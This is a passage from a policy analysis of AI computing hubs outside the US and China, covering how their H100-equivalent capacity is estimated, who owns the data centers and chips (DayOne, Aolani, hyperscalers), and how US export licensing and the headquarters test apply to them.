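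Permits help because they often list backup generators, which developers normally size to carry a site's full load. But local governments outside the United States publish fewer permits, so the method is least reliable in countries where outsiders already have little information. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its data covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Most of the sites it covers are American, and many sites under 100 megawatts are missing. The images also can't show who uses the chips or how much of a site Chinese companies rent.

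The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points to one possible check on these estimates. The research firm SemiAnalysis has its own model, which also relies on satellite images, but sells the results to companies rather than publishing them.

Only a few companies design AI chips in large numbers, and most of them report revenue every quarter, so their sales give the best estimate of the world total. Sales figures are much less useful for locating the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explorer tracks the big American cloud companies, the developer xAI, and Chinese customers as a group, but it combines other owners, such as Malaysian operators, into a remainder. Five American hyperscalers owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, but that isn't the share located in the United States, because a chip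 that Microsoft owns may be in Johor.

Customs records fill part of the gap, since a chip has to cross a border to reach a hub, but the customs categories are broad. The codes Nvidia uses for its AI servers cover basic laptops too (TrendForce, 2025). Countries also record the same shipment differently. Taiwan lists the country it ships a server to, while China lists the country that made it (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, *No Red Flags*, 2026). When a Taiwanese server reaches China through Malaysia, Taiwan therefore records an export to Malaysia and China records an import from Taiwan.

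Two countries' records of the same trade can differ. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Subtracting Malaysia's recorded exports from its imports will therefore overstate its stock of servers.

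**Power capacity.** Power capacity is the easiest measure to find, because utilities and developers discuss it often. But converting it to computing power requires a guess about which chips a data center uses. That guess matters a great deal, especially for China, whose own chips do less work per watt. Europe 2031, using ownership data from Epoch AI, puts China's share of the world's AI computing at about 11 percent in gigawatts but only about 5 percent in H100-equivalents.

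### From megawatts to chips

The conversion is one division:

number of chips = site power ÷ (power per chip, including its share of the server × cooling overhead)

The power per chip has to include the ordinary processors, memory and network equipment around it. For servers without a usable data sheet, Epoch AI estimates this total by multiplying the chip's rated power by 1.74, a factor it takes from Nvidia's GB200 rack. The cooling overhead is the site's full power capacity divided by its IT power. Epoch AI assumes 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other operators. In Johor's climate, 1.4 seems safer. Empyrion is aiming for less than 1.3 with liquid cooling and less than 1.4 with air.

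Nusajaya's eight newer buildings have 423 megawatts of IT power and 550,000 H100-equivalents between them, and they appear to run the B300, the processor inside Nvidia's GB300. Epoch AI counts a GB300 as 2.5 H100-equivalents in its cluster database, so the buildings would hold 220,000 chips, at 1.92 kilowatts each. But Epoch AI seems to have calculated the number of chips from the power, so 1.92 kilowatts is probably the figure it assumed. Its older cluster database implies a much higher figure of 3.5 kilowatts per GB300, based on 63 megawatts for 18,000 of them.

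A shipment of 35,000 GB300s, about twice what the Saudi company Humain plans for its first phase, would have the computing power of 87,500 H100s (35,000 × 2.5). At 1.92 kilowatts each, the chips would need 67 megawatts of IT power, or 94 megawatts for the whole site with a cooling overhead of 1.4. The same figures can be used to convert a site's power into a number of chips. A 1-gigawatt campus could run about 371,000 GB300s (1 million kilowatts divided by 1.92 × 1.4), equivalent to 930,000 H100s.

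| Assumption | Site power for 35,000 GB300s | GB300s on a 1-gigawatt campus | H100-equivalents on that campus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.92 kW per chip, cooling overhead 1.2 | 81 MW | 433,000 | 1.08 million |
| 1.92 kW per chip, cooling overhead 1.4 | 94 MW | 371,000 | 0.93 million |
| 3.5 kW per chip, taken to include cooling | 123 MW | 285,000 | 0.71 million |

The largest sites now running give similar results. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data center in Memphis, has 1,246 megawatts of IT power and 1.475 million H100-equivalents. With a cooling overhead of 1.4, that is about 0.85 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt of site power. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which runs Amazon's own chips, has only about 0.66 million per gigawatt, even with a lower overhead of 1.2. A gigawatt therefore supports very roughly a million H100-equivalents today, though a campus using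 only H100s would have about half that.

Estimates of a hub's computing power can easily be off by 20 to 50 percent if they treat IT power and site power as the same thing. They can also be wrong if they misread the product name. Nvidia's GB200 is a pair of processors sold as a unit, and an NVL72 rack contains 36 pairs, or 72 processors. But Epoch AI finds that people in the industry usually mean single processors when they give a number of GB200s. If a contract for 35,000 GB300s meant pairs, both the power and the computing power would double.

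These sites typically draw an average of 60 to 80 percent of the power they could use, according to Epoch AI, because machines stand idle or need maintenance. Estimates based on annual electricity use will therefore understate a site's capacity.

### Malaysia's 23,500 megawatts

Malaysia's trade minister put the maximum demand of the country's 117 data centers at 23,500 megawatts. That averages about 200 megawatts each, four times the figure Fortune gives for a medium-size data center.

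Power stations in Peninsular Malaysia, where most of the country's people and data centers are, can produce 27,000 megawatts. Peak demand has to stay below that because a grid needs plants in reserve. If the reserve is a quarter of peak demand, which is plausible but only an assumption, then all the homes, factories and offices on the peninsula together draw at most about 21,600 megawatts, which is less than the data centers alone would need.

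The figure of 23,500 megawatts for Malaysia looks just as strange next to global figures. The 99 AI data centers in Epoch AI's database, which include the biggest known, have a combined site capacity of 20,400 megawatts. If Malaysia really had 23,500 megawatts of GB300s, the formula would imply 8.7 million chips, or almost 22 million H100-equivalents, while Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million.

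Most of the minister's 23,500 megawatts must be power that operators have only reserved, because the data centers running at the end of 2025 had about 4% of that capacity. The former project manager who spoke to Mustaffa said operators reserve power early to fix the price, and because the profit from having it when customers arrive can exceed the penalty for leaving it unused. The figure may be useful for planning power stations, but it is not a useful measure of Malaysia's computing power.

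### How the UAE came second in the world

*The World’s Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, a ranking by the Texas data center company TRG Datacenters, put the United States first with 39.7 million H100-equivalents, the UAE second with 23.1 million and Saudi Arabia third with 7.2 million. China came seventh, with 0.4 million. The Abu Dhabi newspaper The National presented the ranking as a sign that the Gulf's ambitions were starting to succeed (Combs, in *UAE and Saudi Arabia among world's top three AI superpowers, analysis finds*).

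The ranking's figures are inconsistent. It gives the UAE 188,000 AI chips and computing power equal to 23.1 million H100s, which would make each chip 123 times as powerful as an H100. A GB300 is 2.5 times as powerful. Saudi Arabia's 54,000 chips would each have to be 133 times as powerful as an H100.

TRG Datacenters took its data from Epoch AI's cluster database. Its total for the UAE is wrong because nearly all of it comes from four entries that Epoch AI marks as planned.

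| Entry for the UAE | Power | H100-equivalents | Chips listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gigawatt UAE–US campus, planned for 2030 | 5,000 MW | 20 million | none |
| Stargate UAE, second phase, planned for 2029 | 1,000 MW | 2.5 million | none |
| Stargate UAE, first phase, planned for 2026 | 200 MW | 0.25 million | 100,000 |
| G42 and Microsoft cluster, planned | 100 MW | 0.055 million | 55,000 |
| Sum of the four | 6,300 MW | 22.8 million | 155,000 |
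| UAE total in the TRG ranking | 6,400 MW | 23.1 million | 188,000 |

The two largest entries give computing power but no chip count, because nobody knows what hardware a campus will use in 2030. Epoch AI made what it calls a very rough estimate of the computing power from the stated electrical power and the completion year, evidently assuming much better chips than today's. Its figure for the 5-gigawatt campus is 4 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt, about four times what GB300s would provide.

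Adding the entries also counts some buildings more than once. Stargate's 1 gigawatt is part of the 5-gigawatt campus, and its first 200 megawatts are part of the 1 gigawatt, so those 200 megawatts are in the total three times.

South Korea's and India's totals in the ranking also come mostly from planned sites. One planned 3-gigawatt site accounts for practically all of South Korea's 5.1 million H100-equivalents, and a 1-gigawatt Reliance Industries project planned for 2027 accounts for most of India's 1.2 million. India would have passed the chip-count test, at about 2.4 H100-equivalents per chip, because Epoch AI estimated a chip count for the Reliance project. The test can only detect entries with no chip count, so it doesn't show whether the chips exist. The American total also appears to include 20 million H100-equivalents for a rumoured Meta campus that Epoch AI labels "Unlikely".

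These problems come from how the TRG ranking uses Epoch AI's data, not from the data itself. The Federal Reserve economists also used Epoch AI data, but they put planned clusters in a separate chart and left China out of it because too little is known about Chinese plans. China places seventh in the TRG ranking partly because the ranking compares what Chinese companies have disclosed with what other countries have promised.

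What I find most telling is missing from the top ten altogether. Malaysia isn't there, although tenth-placed Germany has only 51,000 H100-equivalents.

 Nusajaya alone had about 34,000 by the end of 2024 and passed 280,000 in January 2026.

### Shares for the United States, China and everyone else

The older split comes from the known clusters in Epoch AI's database in May 2025. It puts about three quarters of the world's computing performance in the United States, 15 percent in China and 10 percent elsewhere. The newer split, from October 2026, puts 72 percent in the United States, 10 percent in China and 18 percent elsewhere. It is the better figure for the hubs because it rests on customs records and estimates of Chinese chip production, not on announced clusters. The two methods differ too much for the change from 10 to 18 percent to show growth in the hubs.

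China's share is the least certain of the three, at 5, 10 or 15 percent depending on the method, partly because of smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of the country's computing power, giving China a total of about 2 million, or 12 percent of Stanford HAI's world total. The smuggled chips alone would be about 4 percent of the world total, so if many of them are still recorded as imports to Malaysia or its neighbours, the hubs' share is too high by up to a few percentage points.

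Stanford HAI put the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page gives growth in computing capacity of 2.6 times in a year, which would bring the total to around 44 million about a year later. The estimate from satellite data is somewhat lower. The 99 known sites have 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, which comes to 17 million H100-equivalents at about 1,100 per megawatt. If those sites hold 46 percent of the world's capacity, the total is about 38 million, though the uncertainty in coverage alone gives a range of 22 to 58 million. Taking 40 million as a round figure, the 13 percent outside the United States, China and Europe is about 5 million H100-equivalents.

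### The main hubs

The ranges below come from different methods and dates, so they can't be used to rank the hubs. The 2025 figures for the UAE, Saudi Arabia and India were calculated by taking the chips in the TRG ranking, subtracting the large planned projects, and assuming that every remaining chip is as fast as a GB300. The database behind these figures covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's computing performance, so the true totals could be several times higher.

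| Hub | H100-equivalents | Basis | Large projects announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 0.28–1.6 million, late 2026 | Low: Nusajaya as of January 2026. High: all capacity thought to be running in the country, filled with B300s | Up to 7 GW in Johor |
| Indonesia | At least 0.08 million, mid-2026 | Oracle's 72 MW site in Batam alone | – |
| United Arab Emirates | Up to 0.08 million recorded in 2025; 0.3–0.4 million with two planned clusters | Cluster database | 5 GW |
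| Saudi Arabia | Up to 0.09 million recorded in 2025; up to 0.14 million with Humain's first phase | Cluster database | 3.5 GW |
| India | Up to 0.11 million recorded in 2025 | Cluster database | 5 GW |
| Brazil | Under 0.05 million recorded in 2025 | Absence from the TRG top ten | 2.5 GW |
| Japan, Singapore, Thailand | Under 0.05 million each recorded in 2025 | Absence from the TRG top ten | – |

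Malaysia's upper limit is the combined capacity of the 1,000 megawatts running at the end of 2025 and the 233 megawatts that Nusajaya gained by October 2026, multiplied by 1,300 H100-equivalents per megawatt. The real figure must be well below that, because many Malaysian data halls are used for ordinary cloud computing and some of the AI halls have older chips. But the 584,000 H100-equivalents at Nusajaya alone would put Malaysia ahead of every other hub in the table.

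The gigawatt figures for the Gulf, India and Brazil come from Europe 2031, which counts almost 24 gigawatts of announced capacity across those places, South Korea and Canada. For comparison, it estimates the world's AI data center capacity at about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026. It forecasts that countries outside the United States, China and Europe will hold around 11 percent of the world's AI computing power by the end of the decade. Customs records suggest that these countries may have already passed that level.

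Known data centers in these hubs add up to little more than a million H100-equivalents, while trade data imply about 5 million for all countries outside the United States, China and Europe. Canada, South Korea and others account for some of the difference. Nanos and colleagues find a similar gap worldwide, with far more Nvidia chips leaving the factories than known data centers outside China can account for, and they take it as evidence of smuggling. Smuggling probably explains some of the gap, but an incomplete list of data centers would produce the same gap, and the best public list covers less than half of the world's AI computing power.

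## Who owns the facilities, the chips and the computing time

One company can own a data center, a second can own the chips in it, and a third can be their only user. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan Ai Leng, 2026) cites a New York Times report of a similar arrangement in Johor. Speedmatrix, a unit of Singapore's Megaspeed, operated Nvidia chips for the Chinese internet company Alibaba in a data center owned by the Malaysian group YTL.

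The US government had little direct authority over YTL or Alibaba. In November 2026 it put Megaspeed and six related companies, including Speedmatrix, on the Entity List. The listing didn't remove chips already installed. Mustaffa reports that Malaysia's government then had its investment authority tell data center operators not to house, lease space to or serve the seven companies.

### The layers of a data center

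| Layer | Usual owner in a hub | Who can compel the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Land and building | A local company, a regional developer such as DayOne, or a hyperscaler | The host government, through land, planning and water permits |
| Power contract | The developer or operator, as a customer of the local utility | The host government, through the utility and its regulator |
| Servers and chips | The tenant under colocation, otherwise the cloud operator | The host government, because the machines are on its soil; the owner's home government; the United States, through conditions on the chips |
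| Cloud operation | A hyperscaler, a local company or a small AI cloud | The operator's home government and the host government |
| Computing time | The customer, for the length of a contract | The customer's home government |

A data center landlord can lock a tenant out, though it usually can't see what the tenant's machines are doing. According to ChinaTechNews' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026), DayOne told its lenders in late November that it was ending its contracts with Speedmatrix, which had rented 18 megawatts from it in Malaysia. DayOne lost little business by doing so, since 18 megawatts is little more than 1 percent of the capacity it has sold to customers.

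Electricity is often scarcer than floor space, so the power contract is worth treating separately from the building. A host government has more control over the power supply than over any other layer, but if the utility disconnects a site with several tenants, all of them lose service.

Chips and servers make up most of the cost of an AI data center, so their owner usually has the most money at risk. Epoch AI notes that outside investors or the data center's developer sometimes own part of this equipment through a joint venture, and that a technology company may pledge a cluster as security for a loan. A bank that repossessed servers in Johor would have to check US export rules before selling them, because a sale to another Malaysian company can count as an in-country transfer.

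The cloud operator opens and closes customer accounts, and it is usually the only company that can see who is using the chips and how heavily. Many operators in the hubs are neoclouds, smaller and newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips. A neocloud may have its headquarters in one country, its machines in another and most of its customers in a third.

A customer such as Alibaba owns none of the hardware it rents. Washington can't order Alibaba to stop renting, so it has to act on Alibaba's suppliers. Beijing can give Alibaba such orders. Noah Tan reports in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026) that Beijing has required Chinese technology companies to use more domestic chips.

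### Four ownership patterns

Microsoft, a US hyperscaler, runs its own region (a group of data centers from which it sells cloud services) in Johor. *Malaysia’s Data Center Boom*, citing a Wall Street Journal report, names Microsoft among the companies spending billions of dollars on facilities there. A hyperscaler that runs its own region decides which chips to install, operates them and chooses the customers. US officials therefore have one company to deal with, and most of its assets and managers are in the United States.

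Hyperscalers don't always own the buildings they use. Oracle has told investors that computing equipment accounts for the "vast majority" of its capital spending, because it leases its data centers. Its 72-megawatt site on the Indonesian island of Batam appears to be the campus that DayOne, a Chinese-founded developer, is developing there with Indonesia's sovereign wealth fund. If so, DayOne and the Indonesian state jointly own the building that houses Oracle's chips.

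YTL is a local operator. A local owner may supply only the building and leave the chips to a tenant, as in the Speedmatrix case. In the Gulf, state-backed companies such as G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia aim to control more of the layers themselves. Nvidia uses the term "sovereign AI" for computing projects that governments outside the United States support in their national interest. Epoch AI estimates that these projects made up around 15 percent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but finds that companies rather than states seem to own most of them. Calling a project sovereign AI therefore doesn't mean that a government can decide who uses its chips.

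Aolani Cloud, a small South-east Asian company, plans to install about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia for one tenant, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* says Aolani would formally own and operate the cluster. The Standard's *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips* reports that the hardware could cost more than $2.5 billion, and that Aolani was running about $100 million worth at the time. At 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, the cluster would have about 90,000 H100-equivalents, as much as the highest count of all capacity recorded in Saudi Arabia in 2025.

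Aolani could hardly buy 25 times its existing hardware without a customer lined up, so ByteDance's commitment probably makes the purchase possible. Noah Tan says Chinese customers in the region typically reserve capacity for five to seven years. In the Carnegie model of data center finances, chips are replaced every four years. On that assumption, if ByteDance signed a contract of typical length, it would use the chips for their whole economic life, and Aolani, the legal owner, would be left with hardware of little value.

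Before November 2026, the arrangement also kept the purchase clear of the headquarters test, because Aolani would receive the chips and ByteDance would not.

### GDS and DayOne

DayOne is the clearest example of a Chinese-founded operator abroad. It began in 2022 as GDS International, the overseas arm of GDS Holdings, a large data center company in Shanghai. GDS had opened a campus in Johor by 2023. In 2021, the Chinese government published a three-year plan that called on data center operators to expand abroad, according to The Star's *Malaysia reins in data centre growth, complicating China's AI chip access*.

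GDS gave up control of its overseas business in stages. During 2024 the business raised about $1.9 billion from investors including SoftBank's Vision Fund, the American investment firm Coatue and Ken Griffin, head of the hedge fund Citadel. It relaunched as DayOne on 1 January 2025, with headquarters in Singapore. DayOne (2024) announced that its governance, operations, finances and technology were now autonomous, and that independent directors from its investors held more than half of its board seats.

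The stake held by DayOne's parent, GDS, has kept falling. GDS held an estimated 24 percent before January 2026, when DayOne bought back $385 million of its shares from it. GDS Holdings (2026) put the stake at about 19.9 percent in late April, worth over $2.2 billion. DayOne then completed a $4.5 billion funding round led by Coatue and Hillhouse, an investment firm founded by Zhang Lei. Coatue and Hillhouse are now DayOne's largest shareholders, according to *DayOne Closes $4.5B Series C as GDS’ Overseas Unit Eyes $20B IPO* (Cole, 2026).

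The leadership has changed less than the shareholders. William Huang is chairman and chief executive of GDS and also chairs DayOne. Gary Wojtaszek was vice-chairman of DayOne when it relaunched, and GDS Holdings' *Announcement of the Second Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) lists him as a GDS director. In the same document, GDS warns that some of its shares carry extra votes, which give their holder significant influence however other shareholders vote. The warning is about GDS, not DayOne, but it shows why the percentage of shares someone holds is a poor measure of their control.

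On its face, DayOne passes the headquarters test. It is headquartered in Singapore, a shareholder with 19.9 percent is not normally a parent company, and who chairs the board is not part of the test. Passing matters less to DayOne than it would to a cloud company, because DayOne mostly rents space and power to tenants who bring their own chips.

The separation probably did more for DayOne's access to customers and capital. American cloud companies may hesitate to put their servers in a Chinese company's building, and DayOne had been planning a US share listing that could value it at up to $20 billion. Lee Ting Han, an official who coordinates data center development in Johor, told Reuters that Chinese companies rebrand to attract a wider range of clients because they understand the trade tensions. But DayOne's chief executive, Jamie Khoo, said the company had always intended to separate from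 GDS because the two operate under different regulatory regimes.

Asia Tech Review's *DayOne* calls the method simple and easy to copy: spin out the foreign assets, dilute the parent, recruit well-known investors and directors, and perhaps choose a new name. If other companies copy it, company registers will become less useful to export officials, who would see a Singaporean company with American shareholders but still have to find out who makes the decisions and who rents the space.

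DayOne paused its listing plans as the Megaspeed investigation widened. American investors and banks can evidently pressure a landlord that US export rules barely cover, but only while it wants their money.

### What five hyperscalers own

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI measured computing power in H100-equivalents and counted chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon.

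Epoch AI estimated each chip maker's sales, then divided the chips among buyers. Nvidia doesn't publish its customers' purchases, but it has told investors that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data center revenue. To divide that half, Epoch AI used outside analysts' figures, such as the research firm Omdia's estimate that Microsoft bought 485,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024 and Meta bought 224,000.

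Epoch AI then compared the results with each company's capital spending. Analysts had put Meta at about 11 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia chips would have become a smaller part of Meta's budget while Meta was rapidly expanding its AI capacity. Epoch AI thought this unlikely and raised the estimate to about 13 percent. It put Microsoft at 21 percent, Amazon and Google at about 9 percent each, and Oracle at 7 or 8 percent.

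The five together therefore accounted for somewhat over 55 percent of Nvidia's data center sales in 2025. Much of the difference between that and 71 percent comes from chips the hyperscalers design themselves. Epoch AI assigns all of Google's TPUs to Google and all of Amazon's Trainium chips to Amazon, which was reasonable for 2025 but will be less so as outside customers such as Anthropic buy their own TPUs.

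Epoch AI earlier put the five companies' share at about two thirds, up from around 60 percent at the start of 2024. It has since raised its figure for the start of 2024 to 63 percent, so revised data may explain some of the apparent increase between the two publications.

For compute hubs, the 71 percent figure has more serious gaps:

- **Location.** The data cover owners, not places. If the countries outside the United States, China and Europe hold about 13 percent of the world's AI computing power, the five hyperscalers could own all of it. They could also own none of it, because companies outside both China and this group own roughly a fifth of the world total.
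- **Use.** Epoch AI credits rented chips to the cloud company that rents them out. If a Shanghai company rents from Microsoft in Johor, the chips count as Microsoft's.
- **Small owners.** Neoclouds, even the largest, fall into a category called "Other", which Epoch AI has not broken down in full. Aolani's planned cluster would probably end up there.
- **Timing.** Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a server assembler. The chips may not start work in a data center until months later.

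Smuggled chips shouldn't affect the 71 percent much. Nvidia recorded those sales too, so the chips are presumably already in the world total under some other owner.

### American and Chinese money in South-east Asia

American hyperscalers are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure across Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to Noah Tan. Aolani's cluster works out at about $69,000 per chip, including the server, and computing equipment makes up around 80 percent of an AI data center's cost. On those figures, $21 billion would pay for data centers with about 240,000 chips, or 600,000 H100-equivalents. This is only slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for DayOne's Nusajaya campus in October 2026. The hyperscalers' real total would be lower if some of the money pays for ordinary cloud computing.

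Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in investment as a data center hub since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The Star reports that the investors include Google and Huawei.

Across all industries, Malaysia approved about RM60 billion from American investors and about RM38 billion from investors recorded as Chinese in the first nine months of 2026. Even if all of this money had gone into data centers and cloud computing, American investors would have accounted for just under half of the RM123.5 billion approved for such projects, and Chinese investors for at most 31 percent.

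Mustaffa reports that Singapore's total was also about RM38 billion, but this figure is harder to interpret. DayOne alone has committed more than RM28 billion in Malaysia up to the end of 2026, and official statistics may count all of it as Singaporean because the company has its headquarters in Singapore. American companies can also invest through Singapore subsidiaries. The limits above therefore apply only to the investor's recorded nationality, and the true American and Chinese shares could both be higher.

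### American ownership as a safeguard

US officials can question, fine or prosecute an American company at home, but with a Malaysian neocloud they may have to rely on the host government's help or threaten to cut off future chips. American ownership would also mean that a few large companies owned more of the hubs' computing power. Noah Tan notes that BIS already struggles to enforce its controls on hardware, and checking five hyperscalers should take fewer inspectors than checking dozens of neoclouds. The November 2026 rule reflects this reasoning by exempting US-headquartered companies from some licence requirements if they report to BIS.

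In *Global Compute and National Security*, a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, Egan (2025) argues that the country that leads in deploying computing power worldwide will have leverage over the rules for its use. Egan wants the most advanced training to stay in the United States and its closest allies, while American companies supply less powerful systems to other partners. On this view, if American companies don't build in the hubs, Chinese companies eventually will.

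An American owner can have Chinese customers. In May 2026, Noah Tan wrote that Chinese companies could legally rent advanced chips from American clouds, even in data centers inside the United States. BIS could have attached conditions on remote use to licenses for chips going abroad, but it had generally not done so. For most of the period in which the hubs grew, then, American ownership did little by itself to keep Chinese companies off the chips, and doing so required a change in US law.

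Yet Chinese companies seem to have preferred clouds outside the United States. Noah Tan thinks this is probably because they know US agencies can gather intelligence more easily inside the country. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad. The providers generally say they don't monitor what customers run, but they have the technical means to do so. If fear of surveillance keeps Chinese customers away, American ownership has some effect even without a ban.

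However, the US cannot use American ownership of a cloud both to gather intelligence on a Chinese company and to deny that company computing power. US agencies can learn about the company's models from the cloud only while the company is using it, and the company loses that source of chips only if it leaves.

It also covers only some of the layers. At a site like Oracle's in Batam, the American company controls the servers and the accounts, but the landlord's staff may control the doors, cooling and power supply. A US official checking whether every chip is still in its rack would need the landlord's records as well as Oracle's.

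### What the host government controls

Host countries can see American ownership differently. Malaysia supplies the land, water and electricity, but a company in Washington state or California decides who gets the computing time, and it answers first to US law. Egan acknowledges that even close allies have called for computing power that doesn't come from the United States. The AI Diffusion Rule probably strengthened that desire, even though it was not enforced. Egan says it showed other countries that the United States was willing and able to control their access.

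Egan suggests technical privacy protections as one way to address these sovereignty concerns. For example, a system might encrypt a customer's data so that the cloud operator can't read it. This would help a Malaysian hospital that worries about American surveillance. But it would also make it harder for the operator to notice a customer training a model it shouldn't, so Washington would lose some of the supervision that makes American ownership attractive to it. The operator could still check customers' identities, since that doesn't require reading their data.

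Local ownership gives a host country more say, though less than the word "sovereign" implies. A Malaysian owner can give priority to Malaysian universities or companies, and a foreign government can't simply order it to hand over records. But the owner still needs American chips when its current ones wear out, and US conditions apply to those chips whoever owns them. Noah Tan warns that expensive checks on customers could push foreign-owned data centers towards Chinese suppliers. He adds that those suppliers have very few AI chips to export in the near term, which weakens the threat to switch.

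Host governments have the most bargaining power before a data center opens, when the developer still needs land, permits and a grid connection. At that stage they can ask for a share of the computing time or the right to inspect customer records. Once the site is open, their main threat is to close or disconnect it, which would also hurt local users and discourage other developers from building there.

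## Licensing chips for hub countries and the Gulf agreements

The exporter, typically the chip designer or the company that assembles the servers, usually applies for the US licence to ship chips to a data center in Abu Dhabi. The application gives the type and number of chips, the company that will receive them and the end users. BIS consults the Departments of State, Defense and Energy before it decides. A licence can set conditions on how the recipient guards the chips and whom it lets use them, so the US government can influence how a foreign data center operates, but only if the shipment needs a licence. From late 2023 to November 2026, shipments to Riyadh needed one, while shipments to Johor generally did not. Shipments to Abu Dhabi initially faced the same requirement as those to Riyadh, but the US partly relaxed it in July 2026.

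### The 2023 rules and the headquarters test

The difference goes back to the chip controls that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rewrote in October 2023. They covered the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar because all three were in Country Group D:4, the BIS list of countries that raise missile-technology concerns. Malaysia wasn't on that list, so it could import AI chips freely.

The same rules introduced the headquarters test, which took effect on 17 November 2023. Under this test, an exporter needs a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country such as China, wherever the chips are going. For example, the exporter needs a licence to sell to a Beijing company's subsidiary headquartered in Singapore. The same applies if the parent is headquartered in Hong Kong, because US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China.

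The test is fairly easy to apply, since the location of a company's headquarters is usually public, but it does not affect who rents the chips afterwards.

### Approved data centers

Separate licences work well for a customer that buys one batch of equipment but badly for an AI data center, whose owner orders thousands of chips over several years and can't open on time if one application is held up. BIS therefore extended its validated end user programme to data centers in October 2024. It had created the programme in 2007 for trusted civilian buyers in China.

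A data center company applies once and discloses its ownership, its customers and the security of its buildings and networks. If US agencies approve it, exporters can ship chips to it without an individual licence for each order, as long as the company meets the security conditions. This shifts US scrutiny from individual shipments to the operator. Applying could be worthwhile for a company in the UAE, but a Malaysian company had little reason to apply because its suppliers didn't need licences anyway.

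### The AI Diffusion Rule

Three months later, in its last days, the Biden administration tried to bring advanced chip exports worldwide under one licensing system. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to export advanced chips to any destination. It also required one to export the weights (the stored numbers that make up a trained model) of the most advanced closed models. BIS made the rule global because Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy chips, and because it saw some risk of theft or diversion even when an approved company operated in an allied country. It ruled out a flat ban because it conceded that US developers might need to build large clusters abroad to keep their lead.

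The result was a set of exceptions and quotas that sorted countries into three groups, which most people called tiers.

| Tier | Members | Basic treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and 18 close allies, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom | No cap for companies with headquarters in the group |
| Middle | Most other countries, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Malaysia, Singapore, India and Brazil | A national cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027 |
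| Bottom | Macau and the D:5 countries, including China | Presumption of denial |

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the cap came to about 49,900 H100s or about 20,000 GB300s. The Biden administration said a country could double the cap by signing an agreement on export controls and technology security.

Three routes lay outside the cap. A buyer could receive up to about 1,700 H100s' worth of chips a year without using any of its country's quota, which covered most universities and hospitals. A company from a middle-tier country could seek approval as a "national" validated end user, and then receive up to about 320,000 H100-equivalents in a given country through 2027. Companies headquartered in the top tier could become "universal" validated end users and build across much of the world under a single approval, subject to limits on where they put their computing power:

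- no more than 25 percent of it outside the top-tier countries
- no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country
- for US companies, at least 50 percent in the United States

A US cloud company that owned the equivalent of 1 million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 at home. It could have put up to 250,000 across the middle tier, with at most 70,000 each in Malaysia and the UAE. These ceilings would have risen as the company grew, but any large project in the middle tier would have needed matching growth at home or in allied countries.

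DayOne's Nusajaya campus in Johor grew from about 34,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to more than 280,000 in January 2026, an increase roughly five times Malaysia's basic three-year cap. Under the rule, a campus of that size could have gone ahead only if approved companies owned most of the chips. BIS would have known who those companies were, which it often didn't know under the system that actually applied.

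### What remained after May 2025

BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, two days before exporters had to start complying with most of it, so the quotas never applied to any shipment. According to Morrison Foerster, US industry and partner governments had protested against the rule. The timing also suited President Trump, who was about to visit the Gulf.

The text of the rule stayed in the EAR for another eighteen months, so a shipment of H100s to almost any country still formally needed a licence or an exception. Exporters had to read the regulations alongside a press release to work out which parts still applied in practice. BIS kept enforcing the older licence requirement for the D:1, D:4 and D:5 countries and told exporters little about what would replace the rest.

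BIS originally put the headquarters test in § 744.23, a section of the EAR about end users. The AI Diffusion Rule moved the part covering the most powerful chips to § 742.6, where it became one element of the new worldwide licence requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the rule's new requirements, some exporters asked whether the part that had moved still applied. If it didn't, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia could buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the generation after the H100) without a licence, but would still need one for weaker chips, because BIS had never moved that part of the test.

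On 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) settled the question by stating that the test still applied everywhere outside the United States. The test predated the AI Diffusion Rule, so the decision not to enforce that rule did not affect it.

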